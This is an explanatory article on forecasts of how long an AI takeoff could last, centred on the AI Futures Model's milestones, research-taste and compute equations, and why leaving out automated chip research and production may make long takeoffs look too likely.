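# How long an AI takeoff could last, and how automating hardware research limits it

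## What does the length of an AI takeoff measure?

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from taking over much of the work of AI research to outperforming people at almost everything. The idea is based on a feedback loop in which AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, better models speed up that work, and faster work produces the next model sooner. Forecasters disagree about whether a takeoff would last months or decades. Part of the disagreement is about the computer chips that AI software runs on, which take a long time to design and manufacture.

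The length of a takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to react. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions, for instance about new weapons of mass destruction, in rapid succession. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can respond during a ten-year takeoff but probably not during a six-month one. Safety researchers have a similar problem, since they would need to test and correct each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

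The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify an AI takeoff. It is a computer simulation by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Four milestones and three lengths

The AI Futures Project measures a takeoff by the time between milestones, each with its own test. In every test, the project supposes that the future AI is placed in the present day, so the standard doesn't change as companies and their tools improve.

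The takeoff period starts with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. To qualify, ACs running on 5% of the company's computing power must keep the work going as fast as human coders would without any AI.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next, and can fully automate AI software research. Besides coding, it needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its taste has to match that of a company where every researcher is as good as the best one.

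Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, not only AI research. The test is whether the AI, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough chips. Remote jobs exclude most physical work, so a TED-AI could exist while people still build the chip factories.

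Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project takes "much better" to mean twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

Now take an invented future in which AC arrives in January 2029. It has three takeoff lengths.

| End point | Arrives | Takeoff length from AC |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | January 2030 | 1 year |
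| TED-AI | January 2032 | 3 years |
| ASI | July 2033 | 4½ years |

Two forecasters who agree on every date in the table could still report takeoffs of one year and four and a half years if they choose different endpoints. Published figures also depend on the endpoint. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 60% chance of going from AC to ASI in under three years. The chance of reaching TED-AI in that time must be at least as high, because TED-AI comes first, but we can't work out how much higher from the 60% figure. The starting point can also vary. The group's earlier model for *AI 2027* measured takeoff from a "superhuman coder", a stronger system equivalent to giving a company 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. A takeoff measured from there leaves out the time it takes to get from AC to that level.

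The length of the gap between SAR and TED-AI is disputed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave this as their biggest single reason for forecasting that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, which implies a short gap in many of the futures they consider.

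Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, partly disagrees about the date but agrees that TED-AI or ASI should follow a SAR quickly, because a company that has a SAR can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that people with long timelines usually disagree. They argue that the step from SAR to TED-AI is held up by things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. An AI might be the best machine-learning researcher in the world and still lack the data it would need to become a top expert in another field. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question, and notes that METR's evidence is not relevant to it.

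METR studied AI research at a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The AI Futures Model includes a translation from research ability to general ability, but the AI Futures Project describes it as "very rough". A forecast of the time from AC to TED-AI therefore seems to have weaker support than a forecast of the time from AC to SAR.

### Effective compute, and three things AI could speed up

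To simulate a takeoff, a forecaster needs a quantity that rises as AI improves. The usual choice is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a gain in software efficiency as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. If a better algorithm or better data halves that compute, the software has become twice as efficient.

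Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 300 units, and its software needs only a fifth as much compute to reach any given capability. Its effective compute has grown fifteenfold, from 100 to 300 × 5 = 1,500, which is a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Without new chips, it would have reached only 500.

AI could increase this product in several ways. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production.

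- AI software research raises the efficiency factor, the 5 in the example. A new training method can run on chips the company already owns.
- Hardware research yields better chips and better ways to make them, so that a given budget or a given factory provides more computing power.
- Chip production means building and running the factories, along with their equipment and materials. It raises the number of chips, even if each chip is no better than before.

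Hardware research and chip production both increase the compute factor. If AI had helped with both and doubled the company's supply from 300 units to 600, its effective compute would have reached 3,000. Forethought calls a takeoff that runs on software alone a "software intelligence explosion", one that adds better chip technology an "AI-technology intelligence explosion", and one that also adds chip production a "full-stack intelligence explosion".

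It is hard to say how fast the efficiency factor grows today. Epoch AI's best guess is around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use about the same figure for the recent growth of effective compute as a whole, which includes chips. Both figures can be right only if training compute has not grown, though Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to cover the difference.

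The two factors also don't separate as cleanly as multiplying them suggests, because some software improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore have come from companies buying more chips. If so, software research on a fixed stock of chips would move more slowly than the past trend implies. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the training runs the researchers extrapolated to, so the size of the effect at the frontier is a guess.

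Saying that software needs less compute for "the same capability" also requires a way to measure capability. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now shows its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points.

### From one simulated future to a forecast

Nobody knows the right values for such a model's inputs, so forecasters choose a range for each one and a computer draws a value from each range. Each set of values produces one simulated future, called a simulation run, with its own dates for AC, SAR and the other milestones. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the forecast probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens.

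Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI fully automates AI research, software progress will be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They also estimate that software will then have 6 to 16 years' worth of progress left, at the recent pace, before it nears its practical limits. Their model lets the pace change along the way, but even at a constant pace these ranges give very different durations. With a speed-up of 32 and 6 years' worth of progress left, software nears its limits in about ten weeks. With a speed-up of 8 and 10 years' worth, it takes fifteen months. With a speed-up of 2 and 16 years' worth, it takes eight years.

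The median is the length that half the runs fall below and half exceed. In the example above, the fastest run is about a year shorter than the median, and the slowest is nearly seven years longer. Forecasts of this kind tend to have a long tail, a minority of runs that last much longer than the median. The median doesn't reflect how long those runs last, so it would be the same if the slowest tenth took a hundred years each instead of twenty.

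Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's forecast for the arrival of AC. Lifland's had a 10% chance of AC by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His 50% date is about two and a half years after his 10% date, but more than forty years before his 90% date. The AI Futures Project attributes the skew partly to slowing growth in compute and the research workforce, which means that if AC has not arrived by the 2030s, each further step will take longer.

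These percentages describe the forecasters' uncertainty, not observed frequencies. The AI Futures Project states that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand for whatever they think it misses. Daniel Kokotajlo started from the same model in August and arrived at a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, forty years before Lifland's date.

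### Should anyone believe the long takeoffs?

Takeoff lengths also have a long tail. In the slow runs that make up this tail, the software loop starts and then fades, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. After that, the run needs more chips to make much progress. The AI Futures Model gives the company more chips over time, but their growth follows a projection that doesn't speed up when an AC or a SAR arrives.

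If a model lets AI speed up only software, it is unclear how far to believe its long takeoffs. In a run where TED-AI comes 25 years after AC, the leading company has, throughout those years, an AI that can replace all its programmers and perhaps, for much of that time, one that can replace all its researchers. Yet chip design and manufacturing continue as if neither AI existed.

Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, thought long takeoffs were too common in its simulations, and in August 2026 he gave each run a randomly drawn maximum for the time from AC to TED-AI. If a run draws a maximum of five years and reaches AC in January 2029, TED-AI must arrive by January 2034. SAR comes before TED-AI, so it must also arrive by then, but it could take one year or four years and eleven months. The maximum is therefore only a loose limit on the time to full automation of AI research, and it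 doesn't limit the time to ASI.

Since August, every forecast by Lifland and colleagues has also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had previously been unclear about this. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the group assumed there would be none. A maximum of five years is therefore a claim about what technology permits. If governments or companies agreed to halt frontier development for three years in the middle of a takeoff, the takeoff could last longer than five years without proving the forecast wrong. The November forecasts carry much the same condition, that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and in the same post Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause.

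## How does the AI Futures Model calculate takeoff length?

The AI Futures Model simulates one company, the leading AI developer, from the present onward. At each moment in a run, it calculates how fast the company's software is improving from the company's chips, its human staff and the software's current efficiency. It then updates the AI's abilities and repeats the calculation, recording the date on which the AI passes the test for each milestone.

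The AI Futures Project splits each run of the model into three stages. In the first, which ends at AC, AI takes over coding. In the second, between AC and SAR, it catches up in research taste. In the third, it improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but different parts matter at different stages.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked to two of the modellers for about an hour and then summarised the equations in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He posted it under Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum's copy of the December 2025 announcement. The settings below are from the December 2025 version of the model unless another date is given.

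### Why automated coding soon stops helping

An AI experiment needs code and chips to run on. The AI Futures Model starts with the code, dividing coding into many tasks of varying difficulty. The share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so there is some level of capability at which AI can do every task. For each task, the model adds up the work of humans and AIs. The AIs' contribution depends on how much compute the company uses to run them and how efficiently they do the task, which keeps improving after they first become able to do it.

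More work on one task barely makes up for a lack of work on another, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the total. Suppose AI does half of the tasks at negligible cost and all the human coders move to the other half. Under the model's formula, total coding labour rises to 2.8 times its old level, or to 32 times if AI does 90% of the tasks. The modellers also apply a penalty for having many coders work in parallel. They take roughly the square root of the increase, so a hundred times as many coders are worth about as much as the original team working ten times as fast.

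The next equation combines coding labour with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, X, which is roughly the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

X = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour after taking its square root. C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so it also has diminishing returns. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The median estimate for ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling that depends on the company's chips, however much coding labour there is. That ceiling is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

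The table shows the formula's results if we choose α so that the ceiling is about 20 times today's throughput, which is near the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Parallel coding labour | Experiment compute | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 35 |

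In the model, a company that already has 10,000 times its original coding labour gains only about 55% in throughput from another hundredfold increase. If it gets a hundred times as many chips for experiments instead, throughput rises ninefold. An AC doesn't produce a fast takeoff on its own because, by the time AI does all the coding, the company has far more code than it has the chips to test.

Kwa was not convinced that the ceiling belongs there. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa wrote as an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, uses a formula in which ρ is zero and there is no ceiling. Kwa reports that Lifland objects to this formula because infinite compute would give infinite progress even with a fixed amount of labour. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, and adds that the choice makes little difference to when AI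 research becomes almost fully automated, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in that time. But Kwa also says that the choice affects the fastest runs most, so the ceiling probably matters more for takeoff length, which Kwa's model doesn't attempt to forecast.

### How research taste gets round the shortage of chips

If a company can't run more experiments, it can still choose better ones. In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput:

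research effort = T × X

Doubling taste (T) doubles research effort, even when the company's chips are fully in use. So after AC, most of the acceleration from AI itself has to come from better taste.

The modellers set the median researcher's taste at 1. In December 2025 they assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that each experiment this person selects is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher selects. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Every tenfold increase in effective compute moves AIs up this same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations, even after they pass the best human.

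In the model, AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across everyone who is left. This average hardly rises at first, because the AI replaces only the weakest researchers. It rises faster once the whole company relies on the AI's judgement.

The time from AC to ASI depends especially strongly on the automated research taste slope, which is how quickly AIs climb this scale. For the December version, the AI Futures Project guessed the slope by analogy, from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on various other measures.

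Extending the scale beyond human ability is also a guess. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have roughly 50 times the median researcher's taste, and Kwa had no idea whether anyone could find research ideas that much better. One of the model's authors replied that the full model caps taste, so growth is slower than exponential. The author also cited a survey in which each standard deviation was worth about the same across the upper half of the human range, but it had only 12 respondents and is weak evidence about superhuman AI.

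Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste may not be a general ability, which seems to me a more serious objection.

On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from running experiments, and it becomes less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar areas. Improving taste would then require a steady flow of experiments, and chips to run them. In the model, however, an AI's taste depends only on effective compute, so better software can improve it without more experiments. If the commenter is right, the shortage of chips that limits coding would also limit taste, and the fastest takeoffs would be less likely than the model implies.

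### From research effort to a more capable AI

Research effort improves software efficiency, S, according to an equation that economists know as the Jones model:

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

The parameter β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Dividing both sides by S shows that the percentage growth rate of software efficiency is research effort divided by S^β. With β at 0.315, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by about 20%. To keep software improving at a constant percentage rate, the company has to keep increasing its research effort.

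The program then multiplies S by the company's training compute to get effective compute. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its taste is, which completes the feedback loop.

SAR arrives when the AI's taste reaches the required level. The modellers place TED-AI and ASI by guessing how far above SAR an AI's research ability must be to reach each one. They measure this distance in units of the gap between a median and a top researcher. TED-AI arrives later in a run with a larger sampled distance, even if everything at the company happens on the same dates as in another run. Kwa lists this distance among the inputs that could stretch the time from AC to ASI beyond six and a half years.

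### The taste-only singularity

Suppose a company has fully automated AI research, gets no more chips, and gains nothing further from coding. Better software still gives it an AI with better research taste, which improves the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast research taste improves compared with how fast ideas become harder to find.

Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With chips fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(m − β). If m is greater than β, growth accelerates, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, growth slows.

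The project also expresses this as b, the ratio of the time one doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous doubling took. The equations above give b = 2^(β/m − 1). For the median case, the project calculates b as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2. In that case, doubling software efficiency improves taste by 19% but makes further progress 24% harder, so growth slows by 4% to 5%. Research speed doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency, and the accumulated slowdown makes the next doubling of research speed take 20% longer.

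In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months whether b is 0.7 or 1.2. The difference between the two cases is small at first but later becomes very large.

| Doubling | Research speed afterwards | b = 0.7: length (total so far) | b = 1.2: length (total so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 12 months (12) | 12 months (12) |
| 2 | 4× | 8.4 months (20) | 14.4 months (26) |
| 3 | 8× | 5.9 months (26) | 17.3 months (44) |
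| 4 | 16× | 4.1 months (30) | 20.7 months (64) |
| 5 | 32× | 2.9 months (33) | 24.9 months (89) |
| 10 | 1,024× | 0.5 months (39) | 61.9 months (312) |

If b is 0.7, the doublings never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are. This calculation ignores the limits of intelligence, which the process would run into in practice. If b is 1.2, research still gets faster, but the tenth doubling alone takes five years and the first ten take 26 years in total. The formula allows b to be as low as 0.5, at which all the doublings together take twice as long as the first.

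A simulated company also gets new chips every year, so a run with b at 1.2 moves faster than the right-hand column shows. A run can reach ASI quickly without a taste-only singularity if the company's chip supply grows fast enough or if the run started close to the threshold.

### What the December 2025 runs showed

With Lifland's parameters, 38% of runs had a taste-only singularity, and 17% had a b below 0.7, which is roughly the value used in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. ASI arrived within a year of AC in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. These results don't include the manual adjustments that Lifland's 60% reflects.

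At least 5% of all runs (43% minus 38%) reached ASI within three years without a taste-only singularity. The true share is probably higher, because some runs with a b just below 1 may have taken longer than three years. The AI Futures Project says the growing supply of chips makes its results less all-or-nothing than those of the earlier model, which held compute fixed.

According to Kwa's summary, the median run takes five years to go from AC to ASI. This is consistent with the published results, in which only 43% of runs took less than three years, so the median must be longer than that. The announcement also gives an unrelated figure of 38%, which is the probability that the step from a superhuman coder to ASI is at least as fast as the earlier model's median.

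Takeoffs in the model tend to be faster when they start sooner. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a b below that of the earlier model, about twice the share among all runs. This is partly because some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. The modellers also assumed that if AI coding improves quickly, AI research taste probably does too. Kokotajlo was not sure about the pattern. He suspects that if AC takes until the 2040s, the vast amounts of compute companies will have accumulated by then could make takeoff extremely fast.

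### Compute follows the calendar

The modellers project the leading company's compute and the size of its human workforce in advance, then feed both into the simulation. They expect growth in both to slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. The new model's date for a superhuman coder is later than the *AI 2027* model's, and slower growth in these two inputs accounts for about one year of the difference.

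METR approximates the AI Futures Model's compute projection after 2030 by having compute double in 2030 and the yearly growth factor then fall linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Until 2029, METR's model has compute growing 2.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. It has human labour doubling every year until 2029 and growing 10% a year afterwards, but METR doesn't attribute those labour figures to the AI Futures Model.

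On this schedule, a company that reaches AC at the start of 2030 has about 15 times as much compute four years later, while one that reaches AC at the start of 2040 has only about 8 times as much after four years.

Kwa noticed this effect while trying the model's website. Changing a setting that was supposed to affect only the date of AC also lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's authors suspected that late takeoffs were slower because compute was growing more slowly by then, and checked by delaying AC in different ways. Making longer coding tasks harder for AI to master put AC in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. Slowing the current trend in coding ability instead put AC in December 2039 and ASI in February 2044. Both takeoffs lasted four years and two months. The author later added that a late AC also changes how efficient the automated coders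 are, but guessed that compute growth had the larger effect.

Even if an automated coder in a simulated 2031 could design a chip twice as good as any human design, that wouldn't change the company's compute in 2032. The split of compute between training, experiments and running automated coders is fixed too, so the company can't move chips to experiments when those become the bottleneck. One of the authors said the team hadn't had time to look into a better split and had expected it to matter less than other things.

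The projection may be too low even without any help from AI. Halstead pointed out in August 2026 that the team had not updated it since December, and said he now expected companies to invest more than he had expected then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in November, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute growth, since prices change and some of the money goes on infrastructure. Epoch AI estimated from chip sales that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, the same rate METR uses for the 2020s. The recent data therefore don't clearly contradict the early part of the projection, and they can't test the slowdown after 2030, on which the long takeoffs depend.

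### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, was the year's first revision and did not change the structure of takeoff. Most of its changes concerned the date of AC, though Kokotajlo also made small adjustments that sped up takeoff slightly.

The August version made a larger change by simulating training runs, which added the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms. Retraining lengthens the generation time, which is the time from a better AI to the next AI it helps to build. In the table above, the tenth doubling at a b of 0.7 takes two weeks. If training a new model takes three months, the company can't turn its discoveries into better AIs at that pace. A takeoff whose doublings take years is slowed much less. Accordingly, the AI Futures Project found that the change makes takeoff somewhat slower and mainly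 reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs.

How much retraining matters depends on how long training takes when AI research becomes fully automated. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a growth model of the same general type. It concludes that a software intelligence explosion could much more plausibly finish in under ten months if leading training runs already take a month or less by then. The analysis leaves out gains from improving a model after its main training or making it cheaper to run, which might allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

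The new estimates of research taste have the opposite effect. Lifland raised the taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4. Halstead, giving parameters for the first time, chose a slope of 2.69 and an advantage of 4.35. Kokotajlo kept a slope of 3 and an advantage of 4.

These differences look small, but b is sensitive to them. If nothing else had changed, Lifland's two revisions would lower the median b from about 1.2 to about 1.07. Putting Halstead's or Kokotajlo's taste figures into the same formula gives about 0.9, which means a taste-only singularity. Their other parameters may differ from Lifland's, so these are not their actual medians. Still, a moderate disagreement about taste can determine whether research speeds up or slows down in a typical run.

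Lifland's and Halstead's new figures draw on an evaluation of research taste by an organisation called P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. A reader who asked for the evaluation in August, below the post by Lifland and colleagues, was told it was not public yet. A direct test of taste is better evidence than an analogy with other benchmarks, but outsiders could not examine this one, and choosing well among checkable tasks may be easier than choosing a direction for a whole research programme.

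Neither revision added hardware research or chip production to the model, and the AI Futures Project announced no new version on its blog between mid-August and early October 2026.

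## Does leaving out hardware automation make long takeoffs look too likely?

Chip companies would use an AI that could do chip research, so the leading AI company would probably end up with more computing power than the AI Futures Model assumes. More computing power brings the later milestones forward. Because the model leaves out hardware automation, its forecast puts too much probability on long takeoffs.

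Adding automated hardware research to the model could shorten takeoffs, even though chips and factories take a long time to build. Runs where the software loop fades already have to wait for chips, and in the model AI can't shorten that wait.

### Why the error falls mainly on slow takeoffs

If a run goes from AC to TED-AI in ten months, nearly all of the progress comes from software, because the takeoff ends before many chips that AI helped to design could reach a data centre. Forethought puts the main lag in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new model. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist takes twelve months by Forethought's rough estimate, and building new factories takes years.

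In a run where the software loop fades, by contrast, the company is short of compute for much of the takeoff. Extra chips would directly raise its effective compute and also let it run more experiments.

Forethought's estimates suggest that hardware automation could keep AI progress accelerating in many of these runs. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone is strong enough to sustain acceleration after full automation at about 50%. Adding chip technology raises the chance to 75%, and adding chip production as well raises it to 90%. If an extra loop never stops an acceleration, then chip technology sustains acceleration in half of the cases where software alone is too weak, and the two hardware loops together do so in four-fifths. These estimates are judgements based on limited data, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

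Lifland adjusted the December 2025 results by the same logic. He raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year only slightly, from 26% to 30%, but the chance of doing it within three years from 43% to 60%. If it takes more than a year, the chance that it finishes within three rises from 23% to 43%. He gave two main reasons for his adjustments. One was the automation of hardware and of the wider economy, which was why he raised the three-year figure so much. The other was that a company with plenty of automated researchers could switch to research that needs less compute. In August 2026, Halstead went further in the AI Futures Project's update, writing that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely".

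The correction may be smaller, however. Some runs are slow because their AIs develop research taste slowly, and an AI with poor taste in AI research may well be poor at chip research too. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, because chip experts pass on much of their knowledge in person, their tasks are more varied, and their experiments must be done in the physical world. AI's help with chips may therefore come latest in the runs that most need it. And if a takeoff is long because the AI lacks data from other fields, more chips may not shorten it much.

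### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, software and compute each add 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, for a total of one. Two years after AC, automated hardware work raises compute's contribution to 1.5, which doubles the total to two.

If the gap between AC and TED-AI is 2 orders of magnitude, the company crosses it in two years, just as the acceleration begins. If the gap is 8 orders of magnitude, the company would need eight years at the original pace. With the acceleration, it covers the first 2 orders of magnitude in two years and the other 6 in three, so the takeoff lasts five years. If the acceleration begins after four years instead, the company covers 4 orders of magnitude before it and 4 after, so the takeoff lasts six years.

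| Gap (orders of magnitude) | No hardware automation | Acceleration after 2 years | Acceleration after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 8 | 8 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 11 years | 12 years |

For the two-year delay, let T be the number of years the takeoff would last without hardware automation. At one order of magnitude a year, the gap is also T. After two years T − 2 orders of magnitude remain, and at twice the pace they take half as many years. For any T above 2, the new length is therefore:

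2 + (T − 2)/2

A takeoff of two years or less stays the same. A three-year takeoff becomes six months shorter, and a twenty-year takeoff nine years shorter.

Under this rule, a takeoff lasts more than five years only if it would otherwise have lasted more than eight. The forecast probability of a takeoff longer than five years therefore falls to the previous probability of one longer than eight. Takeoffs of any length are still possible. For example, one that would otherwise have lasted 100 years still lasts 51.

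Including hardware automation may not change the median takeoff length. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a median of about 1.25 years from AC to TED-AI. If hardware automation only speeds up a takeoff after two years, it would not change a median that short. Lifland's median dates for the two milestones are three years apart, but he pointed out that this difference is misleading, because the gap between the medians of two long-tailed forecasts can be much longer than the median gap.

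The example generously assumes that compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold, every year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year, which is only 0.11 orders of magnitude. Adding an order of magnitude a year through better chips alone would require hardware to improve about ten times as fast as it has in the past. If automated hardware work raised compute's contribution only to 0.75, the eight-year takeoff would still last 6.8 years.

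In another respect, the example understates the effect of hardware automation, because it holds software's contribution at 0.5 throughout. More chips would also speed up software research. And if the software loop is fading, compute accounts for more of the remaining progress, so a given improvement in hardware makes a bigger difference to the total.

The rule also gives a rough check on Lifland's adjustment. With a two-year delay, the share of takeoffs shorter than three years becomes the share that would otherwise have lasted less than four. In the December runs, 43% of takeoffs to ASI took less than three years and half took less than about five, so that share is between 43% and 50%. Starting the acceleration one year after AC would raise the share under three years only to about 50%. To reach Lifland's 60%, hardware would have to more than double the overall pace, or his other reasons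 would have to contribute a good deal. The real model doesn't have constant growth rates, so this check can't show that 60% is too high, but it suggests that hardware would have to help early and a lot.

### What if the chips don't arrive?

The forecast could also err in the other direction and make long takeoffs look too unlikely. The AI Futures Model assumes that the company's compute keeps growing, although more slowly after 2030. If shortages of money, chips, memory or power leave the company with less compute than projected, the runs that depend on compute will take longer.

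Slow runs depend heavily on this assumption, and the tail is long even with it. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from AC to ASI was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten, "or maybe a bit more".

Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute partly by taking a growing share of the world's, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun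 to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that present trends can continue until 2030. But by its figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the total capacity of leading AI chips was growing only 2.3-fold. A frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of that capacity. At those rates, a single run would need all of the capacity within five to seven years. A one-year takeoff could finish well before then, but a ten-year takeoff could not rely on the same growth throughout.

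Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. It projects that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. There is little sign of the slowdown so far. The projection started with OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

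Some of the expected shortages might ease once a takeoff begins. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. If a company could replace its whole coding staff with AI and sell the same AI to others, that condition would probably be met. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the next decade, although they still consider a large expansion plausible. AI could supply some of the missing expertise, but perhaps not the labor needed to install and repair the machines. Forecasts that assume no takeoff are therefore a poor guide to chip supply during one, particularly where the limit is money or expertise.

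### Which error is larger?

We can use the invented company to compare the two errors. Suppose compute contributes 0.25 orders of magnitude a year from the start, instead of 0.5, and hardware research is never automated. The slower compute growth then makes takeoffs a third longer, so a two-year takeoff lasts two years and eight months, and an eight-year takeoff lasts ten years and eight months.

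If automated hardware work again begins two years after AC, it has to add 0.33 orders of magnitude a year to bring the longer takeoff back to eight years, because it has six years to make up a shortfall that accumulates over eight. For a takeoff that should have lasted three years, it has to add 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, because it has only one year to make up the whole shortfall. If the takeoff should have lasted two years or less, hardware automation comes too late to restore its original length.

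Takeoffs of a year or two are therefore more vulnerable to a shortage of compute, although the fastest ones need few new chips of either kind. For takeoffs of eight years or more, leaving out hardware automation is probably the larger error, unless shortages are severe or AI is bad at chip research. But if the extra 0.33 came from better chips alone, their cost-effectiveness would have to improve about four times as fast as in the past.

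Actual growth in compute will provide some evidence. METR's approximation of the model's projection has the leading company's compute at most doubling each year in the early 2030s. If that company's compute is still tripling every year then, the projection is too low, whatever the reason. If it is growing by only a quarter each year, the projection is too high, and takeoffs that depend on compute will last longer than the model predicts.

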